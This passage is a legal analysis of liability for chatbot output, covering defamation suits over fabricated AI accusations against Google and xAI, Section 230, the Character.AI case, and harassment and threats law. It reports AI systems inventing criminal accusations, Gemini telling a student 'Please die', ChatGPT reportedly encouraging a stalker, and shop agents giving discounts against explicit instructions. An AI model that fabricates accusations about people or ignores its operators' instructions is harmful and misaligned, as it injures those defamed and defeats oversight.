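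Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, may not need to prove that anyone at Google knew the claim about it was false. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. As a private business rather than a public figure, Wolf River would have to prove negligence and its losses. It also has readers who believed the statement and acted on it, whereas Walters had none and Starbuck has yet to name any.

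Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* puts Wolf River's claim at between $110 million and $210 million, including the cancelled contracts. Wolf River will still have to show that it lost each sale because of the overview, and not because of a competitor's price or a customer's change of mind.

Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google tried to move the case to federal court. A letter served with the complaint had put the company's losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled on 9 January 2026 that Google had acted too late. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that the letter had already given Google enough information to know that it could ask for a federal court. The case returned to state court, and no decision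 on whether Google was careless has yet been reported.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for C$1.5 million. An AI Overview had allegedly listed him as a convicted sex offender, and he thought the error came from articles about another man with the same surname. The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026) quotes his claim that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that the feature could return untruths. He did not have to prove this to establish defamation under Canadian law, but proof would have supported his request for punitive damages. He also argued that Google should not be less liable for its software than it would be for a human spokesperson (The Canadian Press, 2026). He ended the suit on 29 July, so no court will rule on that argument in his case (105.9 The Region,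 2026).

### Should a complaint create a duty to act?

Volokh has argued since 2023, in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, that an AI company can be liable even to a public figure if it is notified of a specific falsehood and does nothing to stop its model from repeating it. On The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he applied this to Starbuck's allegation that Google kept publishing falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them. He wrote that this might be enough for actual malice, because the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. The law would not require the company to act, but its inaction would become evidence against it.

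This avoids the weakness of Walters's argument, under which OpenAI could have escaped blame only by withdrawing ChatGPT. A company need not predict every falsehood, and the person who knows best that a statement is false must first report it. Benesch advises plaintiffs' lawyers to focus on repetition and notice for similar reasons. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a tort law expert, finds most of the paper persuasive but thinks the prospects for liability are in some ways "less grim" than Volokh supposes.

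One objection is the cost of checking complaints. A politician whom several women have accused can send the same letter as one who has never been accused. If ignoring a letter is dangerous and checking it is expensive, a company's cheapest response is to have the chatbot refuse to discuss anyone who complains. Users would then lose true information along with false.

The actual malice standard reduces this danger. Guilty people also deny accusations, so a bare denial does not give a company knowledge that an accusation is false. A complaint that an employee can check in a few minutes can give it that knowledge. Starbuck could point to cited articles that did not exist, and Keene to a Wikipedia page that did not contain what Google attributed to it. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users might still receive a great many such complaints, and private plaintiffs, who need to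 prove only negligence, could demand more of it. Few people have sued so far. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* gives Volokh's count of nine such cases in American courts by mid-2026.

It is also uncertain whether a company can stop a model from repeating a false claim. Unlike a newspaper, which can take down an article that contains an error, a chatbot has no stored article to remove. Google told Blackburn that hallucinations were unavoidable in all large language models and that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Blackburn (2025) rejected both answers as inadequate. In Delaware, Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so in his complaint.

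A company can prevent a particular falsehood even if it cannot stop its chatbot from making false statements in general. Aesthetify, the German clinic, added a filter that removed the word *Facharzt* from its chatbot's replies. Google could similarly block replies that combine Starbuck's name with a criminal accusation, or suppress a cited article when its link does not open. These filters would make mistakes. Gemma gave its imaginary accusers new names in successive replies, so a filter for one name would miss the next. A filter on the plaintiff's name might block true statements about someone else who shares it, as another man shared MacIsaac's surname.

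However, a company does not need a perfect filter to avoid actual malice. If its engineers tried a sensible fix, tested it and believed that it worked, they were at most careless when the falsehood came back. Google's statement that it dealt with the Bard errors in 2023 could therefore help its defense. The statement would help less if Google learned from the 2025 letters that the problem had returned and did not investigate.

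Google's ability to stop a statement also depends on the product. Gemini runs on Google's computers, so the company can filter every reply before a user sees it. Blackburn put Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million, and Google has no practical way to change copies on other people's machines. A person who runs one of those copies is its deployer and learns nothing from a letter sent to Google. Starbuck has not specified whether the Gemma replies came from a Google website or a downloaded copy, although Gemma accounts for about two-thirds of the statements in his suit.

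## Google's AI search summaries in Munich: whose statement is it?

Robby Starbuck needs his complaints to Google mainly as evidence of what the company knew. Two publishers in Munich also complained to Google, about a false AI Overview, and less than four months later they won a court order against the company without proving that anyone there had known or intended anything. The court asked instead whether the words in the summary were Google's own.

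### Somebody else's scam

The larger publisher combines 12 imprints and sells their titles through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. Its subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, a search for the two terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies and to "subscription traps", listed the features of the supposed scam, and told readers what they could do about it. A search six days later gave a similar answer. The first source for both answers was a law firm's article warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

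The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied to their email the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and referring them to an online form. They filled it in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, the overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

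The Munich regional court (*Landgericht*) granted most of the requested interim injunction on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). In Minnesota, Wolf River Electric is suing over Google's AI search summaries, but it has to prove negligence. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary.

### Why the words counted as Google's

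German courts protect a company's reputation by analogy with section 1004 of the Civil Code, which lets property owners stop interference with their property. The company can bring a claim against a *Störer* (interferer), meaning anyone who causes the interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear it. Courts expect less of an indirect interferer, which contributes to harm caused by somebody else, than of a direct interferer, which causes the harm by its own conduct.

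An operator that only makes other people's pages findable is at most an indirect interferer. It becomes a direct interferer if it adopts the content as its own, which depends on whether a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about concluding that an operator has done this. Google argued that the overview merely displayed third parties' information automatically.

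The Munich court disagreed for two main reasons. First, the overview answered the question in new wording, arranged the answer under headings that none of the linked pages used, and added advice. Second, and "above all" in the court's words, the overview contained accusations found in none of its sources. No linked page contained a claim that the publishers were connected with the other companies or kept changing their name. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

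The first reason applies much more widely than the second. Nearly every overview restates its sources in new words, so a test based on form would make Google the speaker of nearly all of them, while a test based on invention would cover only the errors. Google's public response depends on this difference. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews display web content.

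The ruling also covered accusations that Google's AI had not invented. The overview accused the publishers of ignoring letters and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, and Google produced customer reviews with such complaints. The court held that Google had adopted these accusations because it had formulated new statements from the reviews. Google then had to show that the accusations were true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. A newspaper that turned anonymous letters into its own accusation would be in the same position. But this part of the ruling means that Google can be liable for a fair summary of an unreliable source, which is a much larger risk for a search company than the occasional invention.

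### The protection for hosts and search engines

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts, which are services that store information provided by their users, such as forums and video sites. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided that it acts quickly once it does. The Munich court refused Google this protection because no user or outside website had supplied the sentences that the publishers complained of.

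Even a genuine host could have lost this case, because the publishers wanted only an order, and Article 6(4) leaves national courts free to order a provider to end or prevent an infringement. A host's protection from liability matters more when a claimant seeks damages.

Google relied on a protection for search engines that comes from German case law. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search operator has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot investigate what the pages it lists say because it has no contact with their authors. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews, because a list of links already makes the internet usable and Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting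 anybody.

Google also cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling, which a clinic relied on unsuccessfully in Hamm. In that ruling, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for suggested search terms, but generally only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court replied that autocomplete suggests a question, while an overview gives an answer.

The judges also reasoned that the publishers had nobody else to sue. The law firm had written nothing about them, and no website had made the connection that the overview invented. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that takes some checking to disprove. This argument is strong when an overview invents a claim, but weaker when it accurately repeats a defamatory page, because the victim can then sue the page's author.

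The court was open to the idea that Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). If the duty covered only obvious violations, a company that receives thousands of complaints could quickly dismiss the rest, but under the Munich approach it would have to compare each disputed overview with its sources.

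### Why the links did not help

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check an overview by opening its links. The court applied a press-law rule about people who read only the front page, under which a headline that makes a complete statement by itself can infringe someone's rights even if the article corrects it. The overview likewise made sense by itself and carried no hint that it might be unreliable, and further explanation was available only behind a three-dot symbol. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to open every link.

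In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge gave considerable weight to general warnings and to the journalist's own checks. The German rule is stricter, because a person who makes a statement is not excused by the possibility of disproving it. Checking might not have helped here anyway. A reader who opened the law firm's article would have found a warning about a company with a different name, but she would already have read in the overview that the publishers used different names to avoid identification. She could easily have taken the article as confirmation.

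### An order against repetition

The publishers asked the court to forbid Google to repeat the accusations, rather than to award compensation. They had to prove an unlawful interference and a risk that it would recur. As in the clinic's case in Hamm, fault is irrelevant to such a claim. The speaker's intention does not affect what the words mean either, because German courts read a statement as an unprejudiced and sensible audience would. The absence of a human author therefore made almost no difference to the main question.

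Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition, since machine learning had revised the text. Under German law, a wrong that has happened once creates a presumption that it may happen again, and the wrongdoer normally removes the presumption only by signing an undertaking backed by a penalty, which Google had not done. The court added that, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out the algorithms generating the accusations again. The software's unpredictability, which developers often cite in their defence, therefore helped the publishers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, concludes that switching off one answer is not enough.

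For each breach of the order, Google faces the same maximum fine as the clinic, or its managers can be detained for up to six months. The court did not limit the order to Germany, because EU rules require other member states to recognise the judgment.

The lack of a human speaker mattered only on the issue of free speech, where it hurt Google's case. The court classified the accusation of dubious business practices as an opinion, and the German constitution protects even harsh and unfounded opinions. Judges weigh that protection against the victim's reputation. The court gave Google's side less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. It saw AI search as mainly a business activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate. The opinion also rested on the false connection with the other companies, which would probably have been enough to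 defeat Google's free speech defence.

Two requests failed:

- The publishers wanted to forbid the claim that they worked with a certain debt-collection firm. The court did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false.
- They also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. Neither overview contained those words. Readers might draw that conclusion, but the court could not forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves.

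Google had to pay 80% of the court costs, and the publishers paid the rest.

To obtain damages, the publishers would have to prove intent or negligence under section 823 of the Civil Code, and a court would have to examine Google's conduct much as the judges in Hamm examined the clinic's. Fault also matters if the publishers try to enforce the order, because German courts fine only culpable breaches. If an overview later repeats the accusation, Google can argue that it did everything reasonable to prevent this, but it would have to show, for example, that it had filtered the answers or turned off overviews for searches about the publishers.

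Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on 12 June that the judgment was not final and that Google would appeal. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026. The Munich Higher Regional Court will make the final decision on the interim order, because German procedure does not allow a further appeal of interim orders to the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice can rule on AI Overviews only if a case goes through full proceedings.

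### Grok's post, and perfume in Berlin

A court in Hamburg had already held an AI company responsible for a false statement. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts from its own account on the social network X. It wrote that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government money. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the association found the statement because the exchange was publicly visible. The court issued an interim injunction on 23 September 2025. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now stop Grok from claiming that Campact lives on taxpayers' money.

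LG Hamburg (2025) dealt with attribution in two sentences. It held that xAI was responsible for what the AI wrote because it operated the account, and that xAI had at least adopted the statements by presenting them there. The court also thought that users would take the statements as fact and give them special weight, because Grok described them as based on facts. This is an easier case than Munich, because a company's account normally publishes the company's own statements, and xAI could not present itself as a search engine pointing to other people's pages. It also did not matter that xAI is based in America, because the post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*).

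In 2024 the regional court in Kiel held a business information portal directly liable after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. Because the portal had chosen to let software compile its entries, it could not avoid liability by arguing that no person had been involved. In September 2025 the regional court in Frankfurt accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but, according to PPC Land, dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

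LG Berlin II (2026) took the contrary view on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume distributor had sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition because Google's overviews and its chat-like "AI Mode" answered requests for "scent twins" of famous brands by naming cheap imitations and linking to their sellers. The court dismissed the claims, holding that an ordinary attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google had not adopted the summaries and did not steer their content.

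SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings are compatible. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and users would not think Google was selling perfume. The Berlin summaries also largely matched the pages they linked to, whereas the Munich overview did not. The perfume distributor had also told the court that its case was not about a failure to act on complaints.

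The two courts' results are compatible, but their reasoning is less so. The Munich judges attributed the text to Google because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges, considering the same product, found that Google had no decisive influence on the content because they thought it depended only on what third parties had published. That is true of a summary that repeats its sources, but not of one that makes a connection no third party ever published. The Munich reasoning is therefore better for a defamation case about an invented claim.

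Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, which it considers closer to how AI search works, and warns that treating every answer as the company's statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google similarly argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence. There is a real risk that overviews about controversial people would become too cautious. But a company whose AI responds to a search for a shop's name with "Yes" and an accusation of fraud could be more cautious without being overly restrictive.

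### Section 230: information provided by another

In American law, nearly the same question arises under a statute. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. This protection is much stronger than the European one for hosts because it does not end when somebody complains. A social network that ignores repeated complaints about a user's defamatory post is still immune from a defamation suit over it.

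The immunity therefore depends on whether a chatbot's sentence comes from "another". The argument that it does not is that no user or website wrote that Mark Walters had embezzled money, so if anybody was responsible "in part" for creating the accusation, it was OpenAI. Volokh makes this argument in his paper on "large libel models", and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he remarked that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting content. The court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

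The contrary argument relies on another definition in the statute, under which protected services include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", reorganise it or translate it. Jess Miers, a lawyer who in 2023 worked for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that a language model has no knowledge of its own. In her view, it responds to a user's request by recombining text that other people wrote, and so resembles the predictive tools in search engines that courts have long protected.

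In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google from a claim by a man whose name appeared in a search result directly after the words "indecency with a child". The words came from the entry for a different case on the same page, and Google's software had only shortened the extract. The Munich overview also linked an innocent name to somebody else's misconduct, but it did so in a sentence that existed nowhere else, while the search result in *O'Kroley* consisted of another site's words.

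On this test, Section 230 should not protect a developer whose model invents an accusation, because the model supplied the falsehood. It might protect a close summary of a defamatory web page, where the website's author supplied it. A summary that turns "customers allege" into "is known for" would be a hard case. So American law might protect Google from liability for some statements that the Munich court attributed to it, such as those based on customer reviews.

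By the end of 2025, no American court had squarely decided whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. The rulings in *Walters* and *Starbuck* do not settle the question, because neither OpenAI nor Google relied on the statute in the motions the judges decided. The companies may have doubted that the argument would succeed, and a defendant that expects many such suits has reason to avoid an unfavorable precedent. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but Congress did not pass it.

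### *Garcia* and the freedom of speech

A company that cannot show that a chatbot's words came from someone else may still argue that the constitution protects those words. Character Technologies made this argument in a Florida lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the company's app, Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Many of his conversations were with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had ties to them, for negligence, defective design and other wrongs.

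Character Technologies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. It relied on earlier suits in which parents had blamed a song or a game for a young person's death and lost, partly because the First Amendment protects songs and games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that the company had compared chatbots with protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" have the quality that gets those media protected. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case about social networks whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI is still expressing anything.

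Conway also let most of the other claims continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of an effective age check, but not for Garcia's complaints about the ideas in the conversations. The company had not raised Section 230 in its motion.

Conway only declined to decide the free-speech question in the company's favour before hearing evidence, though some accounts describe her order as a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech protection. She could have returned to the question but never had to, because in January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar suits in other states. They did not publish the terms, and no appeal court reviewed the order.

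### Disowning the words and protecting them

A company that invokes both defences seems to contradict itself, because Section 230 requires the words to be somebody else's and a speaker's free-speech rights require them to be the company's own expression. The Third Circuit followed this logic in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), reasoning that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, Section 230 does not protect that selection. The suit concerned the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking challenge.

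Character Technologies partly avoided the contradiction by relying on its users' rights, which do not depend on who is speaking. This argument has good support in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist publications from abroad, whether or not the foreign senders had constitutional rights. A reader can likewise have an interest in a chatbot's explanation of tax law even if nobody at the company holds a view on tax. The government could hardly ban chatbots from criticising the president because no human had written the criticism.

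But the listener's interest supports less protection than a speaker's. Readers gain nothing from an invented embezzlement charge. American law protects some false statements about public figures only because speakers who fear a lawsuit may also withhold true ones. That reason applies to developers too, since their chatbots might refuse to discuss politicians at all. However, the actual malice rule protects human speakers only if they did not know the statement was false. As Walters objected, a developer whose staff never saw the statement is very unlikely to lose that protection unless somebody has complained.

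The Munich court avoided this result by treating the words as Google's when deciding liability but giving them less weight as free expression. Its reason, that no person held the opinion, is too broad, because newspapers publish letters and advertisements that nobody on the staff agrees with without losing their freedom of speech. A better reason would be that Google could have checked the accusation against its own sources after the publishers complained, and did not.

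## Threats sent by machine: the British Gas letters and chatbots today

A threat can frighten its reader even if nobody meant it. Criminal law usually depends on what the sender meant or knew, which is hard to apply when a computer system sends the threat. The English Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009), a case about a billing system's letters, well before companies had chatbots that could write letters themselves.

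### Bills for a former customer

According to the claim brought by Lisa Ferguson, a property investor, she moved from British Gas to another supplier on 25 May 2006. From August until at least late January, British Gas sent her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit rating agencies. In October she paid a final bill of £158.23 and the company confirmed that she owed nothing, but it billed her again in November. She telephoned, wrote letters, complained to the energy watchdog and wrote twice to the chairman. Some employees apologised and promised to deal with the matter, but the letters kept coming.

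Ferguson sued under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, claiming £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses. British Gas asked the courts to strike out the claim, which means dismissing it without a trial because it cannot succeed. A judge refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision.

British Gas argued that the letters were not serious enough to be harassment. The Act makes harassment a crime as well as a civil wrong, so judges require conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable", not merely annoying. The company said that Ferguson knew the demands were unjustified, and that she should have taken computer-generated letters less seriously than letters from a person. Lord Justice Jacob replied that victims of harassment almost always know it is unjustified. He added that "real people are responsible for programming" the computer, and that a real person has to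 read what it sends. Ferguson also could not tell whether the system that had sent the baseless letters would report her to a credit agency. Nothing she wrote had stopped what Jacob likened to "a monster machine out of control", whereas a customer can at least try to reason with a human debt collector.

British Gas also argued that a company could commit harassment only through a particular person, so Ferguson had to identify either a director whose mind counted as the company's own or an employee whose wrong the company had to answer for. It relied on *Tesco v Nattrass*, in which a supermarket escaped conviction over a misleading special-offer poster because the fault was a store manager's. Jacob thought that case depended on the wording of the trade descriptions statute. He quoted a later judgment in which Lord Hoffmann called the question of whose knowledge counts as a company's "one of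 construction rather than metaphysics", which means that judges have to interpret each statute separately.

### What a company ought to know

The Act forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that the person "knows or ought to know" amounts to it. Someone ought to know this if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think so. As Jacob read the test, a claimant only has to prove what the company sent her and what she sent back. The judge then asks whether one reasonable person who knew all of it would call it harassment. The company's internal excuses, such as that its billing department never heard from its complaints department, make no difference. Jacob doubted that incompetence could be a defence.

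He called this view provisional, because the lawyers had not argued the point fully. Lord Justice Lloyd agreed that the claim should go ahead, but thought a court must first decide whether the letters were the company's conduct, and then what the reasonable person should be assumed to know. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would be remarkable if a company could escape liabilities "which a natural person cannot evade". These views were never tested at trial. The legal news service OUT-LAW reported in *Debt collection can be harassment, rules court* that British Gas had settled for an undisclosed sum.

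Other customers used the Act. In *Roberts v Bank of Scotland* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld £7,500 in damages for a woman whose bank had called her 547 times about money she did owe. New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2013) described the Act as "an effective weapon" for the victims of nuisance creditors.

If an energy company today replaced its billing system with a chatbot that composed its own letters, Jacob's remark about programmers would fit less well, because nobody would have programmed the threatening sentence. But he also relied on the point that British Gas's system had "allowed the impugned conduct to happen", which is equally true of a company that runs a language model.

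It is less clear what information the company has. Ferguson's protests reached employees, whereas a customer's messages to a chatbot may sit unread in a log. Jacob's test would count those messages because they passed between her and the company. Lloyd included background facts only "so far as known to British Gas", which gives a company more room to argue that it did not know about them. Jacob's approach is better here, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability by employing fewer people to read complaints. The Act requires conduct on at least two occasions, so one alarming letter is not enough.

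The crime has the same elements as the civil wrong, but a prosecutor must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. In principle, an English court could therefore convict a company of harassment even if none of its employees meant to frighten anyone. Sedley thought that local authorities should bring such cases, so that customers would not have to risk their savings by suing.

### Recklessness and innocent instruments

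American law doesn't allow that result for threats of violence, because *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires proof that the sender was at least reckless about whether the words would be taken as threats. The jury had convicted Billy Counterman under a test much like the English one. According to the opinion on FindLaw, his messages to a musician included "Die" and suggested that he had been watching her. He opened a new account each time she blocked him.

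The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence. The US Supreme Court requires proof of recklessness, as it does for defamation of public figures, rather than proof of purpose (wanting the reader to feel threatened) or knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, thought that prosecutions for repeated, unwanted contact raised fewer free-speech concerns than prosecutions for a single remark.

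A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to find a person who acted at least recklessly. Under an old rule of criminal law, people who use an innocent person to commit a crime are as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse laudanum, saying it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges applied the rule and upheld the mother's murder conviction. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it directly.

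A court may not need this rule for a chatbot, which it can treat as a tool like a typewriter. But a chatbot, unlike a typewriter, produces words its user did not write, and *Michael* helps explain why the user can still be responsible for them. The mother had not planned for a small boy to give the poison, but she was still guilty because the result was the one she wanted. Likewise, a user who tells a chatbot to terrify his former wife is responsible for the message even if he did not foresee its wording. By contrast, a user who asked for a firm letter and posted it unread is reckless only if he was aware of a substantial risk that it would read as a threat of violence.

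The deployer normally sees none of the messages, so it does not disregard any particular risk. This changes if a manager learns that the company's chatbot has been threatening to have customers beaten up and leaves it running. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, discovered it and done nothing. The manager is in a similar position once he reads the first complaint, though an American prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that the later threats were the manager's own communications.

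The developer is further removed from the threat. It knows that its model may sometimes generate threats, but this resembles the general knowledge of errors that was not enough to prove actual malice in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The case against the developer would be stronger with evidence that it knew of a specific fault.

### "Please die"

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him that he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please." *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* reported that Google called such replies "non-sensical" and promised to prevent similar ones.

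The message was probably not a threat in law, though headlines called it one. It urged the student to die without suggesting that anyone would kill him. Counterman also wrote "Die", but he was a stranger who appeared to be following the woman he wrote to. As far as is known, nobody at Google was aware of the message before the student was, so nobody there consciously disregarded any risk it posed. English harassment law would not help the student either, because he received only one message. English law also makes it a crime to encourage suicide, but only if the encouragement is intentional.

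This leaves negligence and defective design, which would ordinarily require the student to have been injured. If a suicidal reader had acted on the message, his family could have brought claims like those Megan Garcia made against Character Technologies, without having to prove anyone's intent. Because of its promise, Google could no longer call a similar message from Gemini unforeseeable.

### A debt collector's chatbot

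A company is much more likely to have its chatbot ask for money, and American law has special rules on threats made to collect debts. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 applies mainly to businesses that collect debts owed to others, so it normally does not cover a gas company chasing its own customers. A collector may not threaten arrest unless arrest is lawful and the collector or creditor intends it, which is practically never true of an ordinary unpaid bill. It also may not threaten to sue, or to take any other step, unless it intends to do so. A debtor can recover her losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and her legal fees. She generally does not have to prove that the collector knew the threat was false.

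Suppose a collection agency's chatbot texts a debtor that the agency will sue her on Friday. The threat is unlawful if nobody at the agency has decided to sue, even though a lack of human intention would protect the agency from a prosecution for threatening violence. To defend itself, the agency would have to show that it did mean to sue, for example because it has a standing policy of suing over debts of that size.

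The Act excuses an unintentional violation caused by a genuine error despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". An agency whose chatbot invents a threat of arrest can probably show that it did not intend the threat, so the dispute would be about its procedures. A written instruction to the chatbot is unlikely to be enough, since Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents gave discounts against explicit instructions. Software that blocks any message mentioning police or prison, or regular reading of the logs, would be better evidence. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010) the US Supreme Court held that the defence does not cover mistakes about what the Act requires, so an agency cannot plead that it thought the rules did not apply to chatbots.

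Intention still matters for some violations. The Act prohibits calling a debtor repeatedly only if the collector intends "to annoy, abuse, or harass". American courts can infer that intent from the number and pattern of calls, but a customer like the one who received 547 calls would have a simpler case in England.

### People who harass with chatbots

Prosecutors have had less trouble when a person set out to torment somebody. James Florence, a computer specialist in Massachusetts, spent 16 years harassing women he knew. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), between about September 2023 and July 2024 he created at least three chatbots that posed as one of the women, and programmed the chatbots with her personal details. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

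Florence did not write each reply, and the woman was not the one chatting. He acted through software and through strangers who may have believed that she had invited them, but he had the necessary intention when he set up the chatbots. Federal cyberstalking law requires an intent to harass, intimidate or do similar harm, together with a course of conduct. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. His nine-year sentence, reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), covered much more than the chatbots. He had also hacked accounts and posted thousands of fake or altered sexual images.

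In the case of Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, the threats came from the chatbot's user. Dadig threatened and stalked women he had met at gyms and elsewhere. The indictment alleged that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast and visit more gyms, according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, and a judge sent him to prison in October, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

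A friend who gave Dadig the same advice could have been an accomplice, but only if he knew of the crimes and meant to help. The law does not treat ChatGPT as having such an intention, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of the conversations. FindLaw noted that prosecutors did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. The women might still have a civil claim if they could prove that OpenAI was careless and that the encouragement influenced what Dadig did, but his own determination would make that influence hard to prove.

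Developers sometimes learn what a user is planning. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he described waiting for her in a gym's car park and claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI detected the conversations, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) reports that he made a plea deal on charges that included cyberstalking and threats to kill. The court gave him eight years' probation.

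There is no doubt that the threats were Zhou's own, but his case weakens a developer's claim that it cannot know what people use its chatbot to write. If reviewers found a user having ChatGPT write threats to a named woman and left his account open, they would know far more than OpenAI did in the Mark Walters case. American accomplice law would still require that they meant to help him. The woman would have a better chance suing the developer for negligence, if the court accepted that it owed her a duty of care.

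### Blackmail in a simulated company

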